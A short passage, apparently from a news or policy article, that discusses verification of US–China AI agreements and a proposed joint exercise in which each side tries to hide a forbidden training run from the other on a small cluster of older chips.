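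Singer considers the science of verification too young to show what is technically possible. That is a good reason not to stake national security on it yet, but also to start testing it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress. The two countries could begin with a small cluster of older chips at a neutral site. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run from the other, and then they would swap roles. The countries would learn how often cheating went undetected, and neither would have to open a frontier laboratory or slow any research.
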